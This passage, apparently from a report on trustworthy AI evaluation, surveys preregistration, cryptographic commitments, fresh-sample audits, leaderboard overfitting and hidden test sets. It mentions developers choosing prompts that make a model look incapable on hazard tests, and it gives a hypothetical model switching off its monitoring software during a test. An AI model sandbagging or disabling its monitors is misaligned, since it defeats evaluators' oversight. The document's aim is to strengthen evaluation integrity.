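With 20 prompts, τ = 2 points and σ = 1.5 points, the best private score is 4.7 points above average. The fresh seed removes 1.7 of those points and leaves 3.0. A developer with more computing power could run each prompt many times to average out the luck and find the prompt that works best, which would put the committed run 3.7 points above average. If the developer had rehearsed only one prompt with different seeds, τ would be zero and the whole gain would disappear.

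The remaining advantage can include both a general benefit that would carry over to similar questions and a fit to these particular questions. Drawing new questions after the model is fixed would remove the fit. The general benefit should count when measuring the model's upper limit, but not when measuring its usual behaviour. On a hazard test, the developer could instead rehearse to find a prompt that makes the model look incapable, then commit to it.

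To counter private rehearsal, the plan should limit who chooses the configuration or when they choose it. For claims about ordinary behaviour, the plan should use the configuration that customers get. For hazard tests, an outside evaluator should choose or approve it. Asking the developer how many prompts it tried is useful, but readers can't use a commitment to check the answer.

Outside researchers can commit to an evaluation before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its full protocol in March 2026 for models that four companies had yet to release. It later applied the protocol to the six models that qualified. The researchers could not have tested the protocol on those models beforehand, though a configuration chosen on older models may still favour a certain result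 on new ones. This approach is weaker for a developer, which has access to its model long before release.

### PRML, a format for fixing pass marks

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for recording a test's pass criterion before the test runs. Cüneyt Öztürk, the programmer with the HumanEval problem, published it in 2026 along with a program called falsify. A PRML file has nine required fields: the format version, a claim number, the creation time, the metric, a comparator such as "at least", the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the seed and the producer.

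The program writes these fields in a standard form, so that the same plan always gives the same bytes, and hashes them with SHA-256. A public registry can add an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public log. After the run, the user enters the score and the program returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. In the documentation's example, an accuracy of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85. If someone then lowers the threshold to 0.80, the result changes to TAMPERED, although the score would pass either threshold.

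Detecting an edit to a preregistration file requires a copy of the original hash that the developer can't replace. If the user doesn't supply that hash, falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Giskard scenario results* computes one from the current file, so it can't detect an edit.

The nine fields cover the dataset, the metric and the pass mark. The model's name and hash are optional, and no required field covers the prompt, temperature, grader, number of runs or retry rule. The developer also chooses the seed, so it can run the evaluation with many seeds before locking one.

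Öztürk acknowledges most of these limits. According to the program's documentation, a receipt does not show that the run happened after the timestamp, that the result is true, or that the pass mark was the right one. The documentation for falsify's JavaScript version adds that a publisher can register many claims and publish only the favourable ones.

In a funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Öztürk goes further and claims that PRML "proves the bar was locked first". The documentation doesn't support this, because a developer could run its test on Monday, write the plan on Tuesday and still get a valid receipt. Öztürk also calls the missing link between plan and run the main technical gap and seeks $13,000 to close it. Later versions of the program include commands for such a link, but the documentation from November 2026 still warns that whoever ran the test supplies the score.

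Öztürk describes adoption as "close to zero". PRML is one person's work, and nobody else has written an implementation. In Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, Öztürk sought $6,000 in September 2026 to pay outside experts to try to break PRML. Öztürk will put the project into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, someone requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses the format, or builds it into a testing framework. In one completed example, a text watermark was tested against 12 targets fixed in advance, and the reported results include the 4 it missed as well as the 8 it met.

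To show that the format is needed, Öztürk checked whether published evaluations state their pass rules, using all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. This programme tests AI applications rather than the underlying models, and each engagement ends in a public case study or report, according to the OECD. Participants had been asked in writing to publish their thresholds, but Öztürk found that a reader could recover the rule separating good results from bad ones in only three of the 29 case studies, and that only one gave an explicit numerical threshold.

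Öztürk has a commercial interest in this finding, but has published the classification of each document so that others can dispute it. The count shows how rarely readers can find the pass rule. Testers may have fixed the rule beforehand and left it out of the case study, so the count doesn't show how often they chose it after seeing the results.

One assurance firm raised this objection with Öztürk, explaining that its managed assessments already fix the criteria before testing. Öztürk calls it the strongest objection so far. A reader who trusts the assessor gains little from a hash. PRML is more useful when a developer tests its own model, but the developer's control over the seed, the prompt and the number of runs also matters most in that case.

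### Linking plans to run logs

Bronder's study has part of the link that PRML lacks. Each run log identifies the exact repository version the run used and shows whether anyone had changed the files since that version. For the main series, Bronder committed the decision rules to the repository 18 seconds before the run began, and the log identifies that version with no changes. Bronder argues that faking the order would mean fabricating hours of model output.

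The logs tie the published run to its rules, but they can't rule out an earlier, unpublished run. A researcher could run the whole study, rewrite the rules, and run it again 18 seconds later without faking anything. The evidence is also weaker for some parts of the study. Bronder drafted the first set of rules while the run was under way, though before reading any of its output, and one smaller experiment started with uncommitted changes. Bronder plans to use outside timestamps only from the third series onwards.

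The automated finance research system in *Hard to Fool* (2026) makes it harder to discard a run. For studies registered before their data exist, it stores hashes of the plan and of the code that will compute the verdict in a ledger, where each entry contains the previous entry's hash. It judges each study once and writes a receipt before it reads any data, so a run abandoned halfway still leaves an entry. However, an operator who keeps the only copy of the ledger can discard it and start again.

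### Commitments by graders

Graders can use commitments too. In *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), several independent evaluators score the same model and earn more when their scores agree, which tempts them to copy one another. To prevent this, each evaluator publishes a salted hash of its score and reveals the score only after the commitment deadline.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, use the same steps to keep AI judges from favouring particular models, with each judge committing to its score before it is told which model wrote the answer. In their 58-question pilot, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B's answers to political questions 1.56 points higher when it was told which model wrote them. That difference is based on nine pairs of scores. The pilot also compared many combinations of judge, answering model and topic, so some differences would look significant by chance.

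Their protocol prevents a judge from changing its score after the author's name is revealed. But the judge's operator could privately generate several scores and commit to the one they prefer. Deriving the judge's seed from a beacon value published after the operator commits to the judge's model and instructions would remove that choice.

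## Fixing the model before the test is drawn

A developer can follow a committed plan exactly and still publish a misleading score if it had the test questions while building the model. The plan fixes what the developer runs, but it doesn't make the questions independent of the model. Without that independence, a score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new questions. The developer has to either fix the model before anyone draws the questions or never see the questions.

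### Why a score on known questions may not carry over

Suppose a model is only a lookup table that holds the right answers to the 1,000 questions of a public test and replies "no" to everything else. It would score 100%, and a zero-knowledge proof of that score would be sound, because the proved statement concerns only those 1,000 questions. But readers usually want to know how often the model would be right on other questions of the same kind.

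If someone fixes a model and then draws test questions at random, each question has the same chance of exposing an error, so over many questions the measured error rate settles near the true one. This reasoning fails if the developer chose the model already knowing the questions.

Models can come to depend on a test without anyone intending it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

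The effect can be much larger when it is deliberate. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knows the audit data beforehand can get a model certified at over 99% accuracy even though it scores under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They also found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically are at least partly exposed to this problem. Three have no protection against it. The other three don't specify when the developer sees the audit data, but their designers suggest using public datasets. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken. Their evidence is strongest for decision trees, a simple kind of model, and preliminary for neural networks.

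### Commit, sample, prove

Their remedy mainly changes the order of events:

1. The developer commits to its model, much as it would commit to a plan, and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws *n* fresh questions at random from the population of interest and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on those questions.

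Write ℓ(*h*) for the true error rate of model *h*, meaning the chance that it gets a random question from the population wrong. Suppose the auditor wants this rate to be at most *t*. Since a sample can be unlucky, the auditor allows a margin δ and passes the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + δ. If the commitment and the proof system are secure, the theorem guarantees that

- an honest developer whose model has ℓ(*h*) ≤ *t* fails with probability at most 2·exp(−2*n*δ²)
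- a developer whose model has ℓ(*h*) > *t* + 2δ passes with probability at most about 2·exp(−2*n*δ²), even if it cheats.

A model with an error rate between *t* and *t* + 2δ may pass or fail. The expression comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. The general theorem also covers properties other than accuracy. If a pass rule gives the wrong verdict on a random sample with some small probability, the whole protocol has roughly the same error probability. Luck and colleagues work this out for accuracy and one measure of fairness.

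With *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the bound is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. For the same level of confidence, the table shows the assurance that tests of other sizes give when the auditor wants an error rate of at most 10%.

| Fresh questions | Margin δ | Highest true error rate that a pass leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 points | 27.9% |
| 3,000 | 3.7 points | 17.3% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 14% |
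| 40,000 | 1 point | 12% |

Many tests of language models are nearer the top of this table. SWE-Bench Verified, the coding test discussed earlier, has 500 problems.

Private rehearsal is much less of a worry here, because only improvements that carry over to new questions raise the score. For a language model, though, the commitment has to cover the prompt and the settings as well as the weights, or the developer could tune those after seeing the questions. If the model samples its answers, the seed should come from a source the developer doesn't control.

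The auditor also has to draw the questions honestly, and the guarantee covers only the population of questions they were drawn from. Fresh questions don't reveal whether a prompt was chosen to make a model look incapable on a hazard test. The protocol doesn't help with properties that no set of test questions can measure, such as whether training protected the privacy of people in the data.

### A thousand models and one pass

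The theorem covers one model and one draw. Suppose instead that a developer submits 1,000 models, all with true error rates above *t* + 2δ, and reports one that passes. For *k* models fixed before the draw, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the bound

chance that at least one score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k*·exp(−2*n*ε²).

With *k* = 1,000, *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this is about 0.67. The bound almost completely rules out a lucky pass for one model, but here it allows one up to two times in three, even if the commitment, the fresh questions and the proof behind the published pass are all valid.

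0.67 is an upper bound, and the real risk is usually far lower. On 10,000 questions, the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 14% of the time has a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points. A pass mark of 12% is almost six standard deviations away, so the chance that any of 1,000 such models passes by luck is a few in a million. Luck matters much more on a short test. With 500 questions and the same pass mark, one such model passes about 11% of the time. If a developer submits twenty, each with its own draw of questions, at least one passes about 90% of the time.

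An auditor that knows the number of models can compensate with a longer test. The required length grows only with the logarithm of *k*, so about 18,600 questions would bring the bound for 1,000 models back to 0.0007. The auditor can count the models submitted to it, but readers know the number only if the auditor publishes it. If the developer goes to several auditors, none of them knows the total.

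### How a hidden test wears out

The bound for 1,000 models assumes that the developer chose them all before seeing any scores. In practice, developers look at one score before preparing the next model, and auditors can't always supply new questions each time. Auditors often compromise by keeping one test hidden and reporting only the scores. But each score still reveals something about the hidden answers, which the developer can use in its next submission.

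Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The participant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined list will score about 61% on the hidden test, but the same method would get only about 50% on new questions. A team that keeps every change that raises its score can inflate its results in the same way without meaning to. Blum and Hardt show that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions to a test with *n* questions.

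They designed the Ladder mechanism to slow this down. The host shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, a participant whose best is 80% still sees 80% after scoring 80.6%, and sees 81% after scoring 81.4%. Participants therefore get no feedback from small chance gains. With a suitable margin, the worst-case error of the displayed best score is at most a constant times the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*.

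That is a great improvement for large *k*, but the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the theorem ensures only that the displayed best score is within about 16 points of the truth, at the same confidence as before. If the participant had fixed all 1,000 models beforehand, it would be within 2.7 points. The mechanism did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments, where a version of the random-guessing strategy produced only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and got almost the same ranking as the site's own system. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the replay could test whether the Ladder does harm but not whether it helps.

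The reusable holdout protects a hidden dataset that an analyst wants to consult many times. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) let the analyst study a training set freely but query the hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

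Dwork and colleagues showed the danger by generating data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples both to choose variables and to test the result reported an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

Both methods assume that the host knows who is making each query. To handle participants with several accounts, *The Ladder* offers a variant that keeps one record for each leaderboard position. For the ordinary Ladder, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the number of test questions needed for accuracy ε at roughly *M*/ε³, ignoring logarithms, where *M* is the number of accounts. With ten accounts, the test therefore needs about ten times as many questions as with one.

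In more recent work, Luck and colleagues favour replacing the questions. They think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses a test that the developer has largely seen. The Ladder and Thresholdout can keep a test usable for longer if its questions stay hidden, but neither requires participants to publish their bad results.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

Evaluators who test a secret model through the developer's ordinary service have to let the developer read their questions. The Attestable Audits design avoids this by running the test in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of a similar arrangement by Google DeepMind and outside evaluators.

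OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two rounds of testing on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute for verifying and evaluating AI, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software. It had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on a public model and public data.

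*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the protocol. As in Attestable Audits, both parties check the enclave's attestation before uploading their secrets, which here include the code that runs the model as well as the weights, prompts and test code. Each party reviews the other's code before approving the run. A party may black out sensitive passages, but the enclave must confirm that these call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the party or parties they have chosen. In the AVERI round, AVERI's staff judged the model's responses.

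The machine used an NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead, far below the fivefold cost that Schnabl and colleagues expected for enclaves with GPUs. The main burden is now legal agreements and code review.

Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the trial fell short of the design. Gemini relies on proprietary functions that Google could not replace in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or have the enclave check it against the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and get the same hash. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude, but in this trial Google was both the cloud operator and the model's developer, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation.

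If an evaluator is willing to trust Google this much, the method prevents tuning to the test, because the developer sees neither the prompts nor the responses. The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. But the method doesn't prevent selective publication. Trask and colleagues cite the private testing on Chatbot Arena as a reason for their work, but their protocol lets the parties decide who gets the result and doesn't require anyone to publish it. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a score. The evaluator knows about every run it takes part in, so it could publish a complete list of those runs if its agreement with the developer allows it.

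### NIST's hidden datasets

In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026, organisations volunteer models for testing on data that NIST keeps private. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. NIST posts the results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them.

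This arrangement addresses both problems, though it relies on trust in NIST rather than on cryptography. Developers can't train on data they never receive, and they can't withdraw a bad result after the test. However, the posting rule may be narrower than it sounds, because NIST (2026) promises in the programme's road map to display results for "each eligible model" but doesn't define eligibility.

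Developers can still avoid a bad result by not entering. They could also enter repeatedly and learn from the scores, since the road map queues models but sets no limit on resubmission. Public posting would at least let readers count the attempts, if each appears as a separate entry.

The programme started with results from a single model and will accept very few more in its first phase. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on these tests to carry over to new data and tasks. A fresh or hidden sample supports conclusions about the population it came from, and three narrow image tasks are a small part of what people use AI models for.

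### Public questions with hidden answers

Some tests publish the questions and protect only the answers. The hashmark protocol of 2023 does this for dangerous subjects, where an answer key would be a hazard. Experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash each answer together with its question. They keep a question only if other experts independently agree on its answer. Anyone can then hash a model's answer the same way and check whether the hashes match. The hash function is deliberately slow, so that guessing an answer by trial and error takes a lot of computation.

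Hashmarks stop a developer from copying the answers into its training data. But the developer can still read the questions, consult its own experts, and learn after each attempt which answers are right. Hashmarks therefore protect only partly against tuning, and they don't protect against selective publication at all. Developers test their own models as often as they like, and could even claim a low score that no run produced. The format also excludes questions whose answers can be worded in more than one acceptable way, which rules out most long tasks.

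First Proof, a test of research mathematics from February 2026, had a similar arrangement. Its organisers published the questions and kept their own answers encrypted for a time. No model can have learned the answers in training while they stay secret and appear nowhere else. Once the answers are published, the questions are of little use for testing later models. The arrangement does not limit the number of attempts, so a team could generate a hundred proofs and submit the best. As with other hard tasks, one success is still enough to show ability, but it does not show how often the system succeeds or how much human help it had.

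### What outsiders lose when a test is secret

Secrecy protects a test from developers, but it also prevents everyone else from finding mistakes in it. Suppose a hidden test of 500 questions has 25 wrong entries in its answer key. A perfect model would score 95%, and outsiders could not find out why. On a test of dangerous capabilities, such errors would make a capable model look safer than it is, and the developer would have little reason to complain.

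Truong and colleagues point out that a secret design also keeps researchers from analysing a model's failures, checking for bias or disputing what the test measures. They see a conflict of interest when the company that runs a private benchmark also sells services to the developers it ranks. They propose hiding the questions and the answer key but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite NIST's long-running face recognition tests as a partial precedent. NIST keeps the images secret, often even after a test is over, and publishes its protocols and detailed results.

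A published design can show that a test is well conceived, but someone other than the test's owner has to read the questions to catch wrong answers in the answer key. The owner could let an independent reviewer check a random sample, or publish the questions when it retires them. If it committed to the full set before the first test, readers could later confirm that the published questions were the ones it used.

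The commit-sample-prove protocol makes this easier because the developer sees the questions during the audit and can dispute mistakes. The auditor can then publish the questions, since it shouldn't reuse them. Every audit therefore needs a new set, which means thousands of questions at the sizes in the earlier table. Luck and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this: further cryptography that hides the questions from the developer even during the audit, or continuous auditing on the questions that real users ask. They leave the comparison of costs to future work.

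## Preregistered evaluation plans and whether they work

To preregister an evaluation, a developer files a time-stamped plan with a registry before any results exist. The plan commits the developer to a test and also explains why it chose that test, how it will handle a broken run and when it will publish the score. A developer can leave out these details when it only commits to a test, even one with fresh questions. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister studies on sites such as ClinicalTrials.gov, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted.

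A registered plan should give the reasons for choosing the test, so that readers can judge whether it bears on the claim. It should also contain the analysis that turns the model's outputs into a verdict, a rule for departing from the plan, and a duty to report the outcome whatever it is. A hash commitment alone guarantees none of this, because a developer can hash a plan for an irrelevant test. However, preregistration lets a developer change the plan if it publishes and explains the change, whereas a hash check fails if even one character differs from the original.

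### Exploratory and confirmatory runs

In exploratory runs, evaluators try prompts, fix bugs and follow up on odd results to find something worth testing. Before confirmatory runs, they write down a claim and the rule they will use to test it. A 5% error rate has its usual meaning only for confirmatory runs, because nobody knows how many other patterns the evaluators would have noticed while exploring.

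Evaluators can still pursue surprises under a registered plan, though critics worry that a fixed plan would stop them. Suppose that a model unexpectedly switches off the software that monitors it during a registered test of its hacking skill. The evaluators should investigate at once and report the incident as exploratory. If they then want to know how often it happens, they register and run a new test.

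On tests of dangerous capabilities, the label matters mainly for failures, because a single success is strong evidence even if it was exploratory.

### A plan for one safety claim

The table gives an invented plan for a developer that wants to show its model is poor at breaking into computer networks.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the model solves fewer than 5% of the tasks in each of three areas: finding flaws, exploiting them, and moving between machines |
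| Reason | Company policy requires stronger safeguards from 5% upwards |
| Model | Hash of the release candidate, in a version trained not to refuse |
| Committed test suite | 200 unpublished tasks in each area. The report gives all three results, even if a test is abandoned |
| Tuning budget | An outside team gets 100 hours and up to 30 configurations, on separate practice tasks. The best one goes into the final runs |
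| Final runs | One attempt at each task, with seeds from a public beacon |
| Retry rule | Repeat a task only if the log shows a hardware or network fault. After two faults, count the task as solved |
| Pass mark | At most 4 of 200 tasks solved in every area |
| Deviations | Publish each one with its date and reason, and the verdict under the original rule |
| Reporting | Publish within 30 days of the last run, or the claim counts as failed |
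| Expiry | The plan lapses after 90 days, or when the weights change |

A developer with a committed test suite fixes a list of tests in advance and must report the result of every one. Readers can check the reported results against the list to see if any are missing. The list gives them no information about tests the developer left off, so the plan has to explain how the developer chose the tests.

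Requiring a model to pass the whole suite also lowers its chance of passing. A model that solves 5% of tasks in an area has a 2.6% chance of solving at most 4 of 200, and so of passing that area's test. If it had that skill in all three areas and the developer could publish whichever test it liked, the chance of at least one pass would be 7.7%. When the model must pass all three, the chance falls to about 1 in 54,000, assuming the results are independent. The requirement also makes some safe models fail. A model that solves only 1% of tasks passes each test 95% of the time, but all three only 85% of the time.

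Readers can see from the tuning budget that the model failed after 100 hours of expert work rather than one careless prompt. Under the retry rule, unresolved faults count against the developer because a well-timed crash on a hazard test could otherwise remove a success from the record.

### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure for planning, registering and reporting any kind of AI evaluation. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that dates from the late 1990s. It has six phases:

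1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states the purpose of the evaluation, what it will measure and what would count as success. It also lists its resources and risks.
2. **Evaluation design.** It compares the available methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It writes a timeline and collects comments. In step 3.2, it submits everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
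4. **Data collection.** It sets up the experiment, runs pilots, makes the full run and cleans the data.
5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the results are.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions and decides what to do next. In step 6.4, it adds the final report to the registration and explains every deviation.

Registration therefore comes halfway through, before the pilots, which has the advantage that the pilots happen in the open. But the team can adjust its plan after the pilots, and again in step 5.1, after a first look at the full data. An honest team will record these changes and readers can discount them, but a developer that dislikes its score could use step 5.1 to switch metrics and write a plausible justification. Teams could close most of this gap by registering a second, final plan between the pilots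 and the full run, or by publishing the result under both the original and the revised analysis.

Carro and colleagues also consider developers that run a test first and register the plan afterwards. They propose having reviewers comment on the plan. If a reviewer requires even a small change, such as a different sample, the finished data no longer fit the plan and the developer has to run the test again. This only works if somebody reviews the plan, but PREP-Eval allows a team to keep its registration private.

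They respond to the complaint that registration takes too much work up front by noting that a team has to do most of this work anyway, and that a missing test is easier to fix before the runs than after them. But they concede that the procedure works poorly for some evaluations, including those with very short deadlines and routine ones with established methods. Both exceptions are common among AI developers, which often test a model in the last weeks before release and mostly use standard benchmarks. A developer could get around the deadline problem by registering one standing plan for all its releases.

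Five of the paper's six worked examples apply the procedure to studies that other researchers had already published, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none of them tests whether the procedure changes what people report.

### The free choices in experiments with AI agents

PREP-Eval gives the order of work but leaves open which details a plan has to fix. Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, lists them in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which is about experiments that put AI agents through economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks. The list has 31 choices in seven groups:

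| Group | Number of choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | 5 | Model version; how many tokens or turns each condition gets |
| Tools and surroundings | 5 | Whether the agent has a memory; how many agents take part |
| Prompt | 5 | Worked examples; order of the instructions |
| Design | 3 | Tasks; number of samples per condition |
| Handling replies | 4 | What to do with refusals; when to ask again |
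| Analysis | 6 | Outcome measure; which runs to exclude |
| Reporting | 3 | Which models to show; whether to mention pilots |

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, results ranged from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the effect is robust.

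Vaccaro proposes that researchers who want to claim robustness list every model, prompt and setting in advance and report all the results. The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried before registering. Lying in response would put a false statement on record, which is riskier than not disclosing the number.

Some economists have argued that preregistration makes little sense for experiments that cost a dollar and take thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers can easily repeat such experiments until they get a good result. But they can also easily finish the whole experiment before registering it, and the preregistration template only has them attest that they have not started collecting data. Using a random seed that a public beacon releases after registration would be stronger evidence that the reported runs came later.

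Plans can also go out of date during a study, so Vaccaro suggests registering rules for later stages. For example, a plan can specify that researchers will give the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, or switch to a harder set of questions if it is above 90%. Researchers can then adapt the evaluation to a new model without being free to change it after seeing the final results.

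### Registering for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that researchers finalize their method on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released. The proposal uses the rapid turnover of models to prevent researchers from privately trying out the confirmatory test before they register it.

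They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, a model saw what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and judged on which day they ate fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and calories were lower on the second day about half the time.

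Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, looking for ones that an unscrupulous researcher could use to claim that AI reviews are common, or that a diet programme given between two days had worked. They counted a configuration as "hacking" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether each successful hack also worked on the next model released.

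| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Diets | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these comparisons used models that had already been released. To test the protocol on a future model, they registered it on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. In simulations, at least 60% of hacks still failed under the protocol when a researcher registered the most promising configuration, and at least 50% failed when a researcher accepted models from only one company.

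On the diet task, 24% of all the valid results in the paper's table (44 of 184) reached 53%. Of the configurations that had reached it on one model, 27% did so on the next. A hack on one model therefore barely predicted a hack on the next, which suggests that most of the diet hacks were luck. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. On the review task, some of the effect was real, since configurations that had hacked one model hacked the next 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all configurations.

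So on the diet task the protocol removed almost everything a researcher could gain by searching, but it left about a one-in-four chance of a false finding because the threshold was so easy to reach. Thomas and colleagues chose 53% so that they could detect small shifts with a small sample, and they note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%.

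A safeguard that blocked every finding would be useless, so they also built datasets in which the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of cases. The next model confirmed these true effects about as often as the original model did when it judged a new sample.

Waiting for a new model does not replace registration, because researchers who skip it could search again on that model. At least one of the 11 configurations hacked four of the six models released after the registration. The wait is fairly short with or without registration. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

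However, a frozen method may not suit a new model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task under any of the 11 configurations. The plan excluded any model with more than half of its outputs invalid. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't skip a model, and a prompt designed for older models could make a capable new one look harmless. Dangerous capability evaluations therefore need a tuning budget for the new model, even though this gives up part of the protection preregistration provides.

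The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise, or a researcher could disqualify a model after seeing an unwelcome result. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria that a third party could apply to any new release, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Such criteria are hard to write. Their own rule covered "mid-tier" models from four companies and excluded those labelled mini or lite, but it didn't define mid-tier, and a reader could dispute whether Claude Opus 4.7 belongs there. This ambiguity did not affect the main result, since Grok 4.20 came first.

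Registries make it harder to file many plans and reveal only one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes every registration public after an embargo.

### Heart trials before and after registration

None of the AI proposals has been in use long enough to show whether registration changes what people publish, but medicine has a longer record. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

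Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials in advance and all of the later ones. Registration required them to name their main outcome before the trial, so they could no longer measure many things and promote the one that improved. The best evidence for this explanation is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to make that measure their main outcome afterward, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

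But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly, so anything else that changed around then could also be responsible. They found little support for some alternative explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so they did not face much tougher comparisons, and drug companies contributed to nearly all of them, which should have favoured positive results. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, or that closer involvement by the NHLBI had changed how researchers ran the trials.

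A rough count from the published tables suggests that easier targets aren't the main reason the earlier trials succeeded more often. Many of the earlier trials did measure blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most later ones counted deaths, strokes and heart attacks. But among trials that counted deaths or serious illness, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

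Large trials in general also tend not to find a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials, across many areas of medicine, found one on their main outcome. That makes the low rate of benefit in NHLBI trials after 2000 less surprising, though it doesn't explain why the earlier NHLBI trials found benefits so often.

The difference is smaller elsewhere in medicine. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* (2022) compares 222 trials that had registered in advance with 848 that had not. Of the registered trials, 67% reported positive results, compared with 73% of the others. This gap could be due to chance.

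### When nobody compares the report with the plan

Registration can't prevent selective reporting if researchers ignore their plans and nobody notices. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

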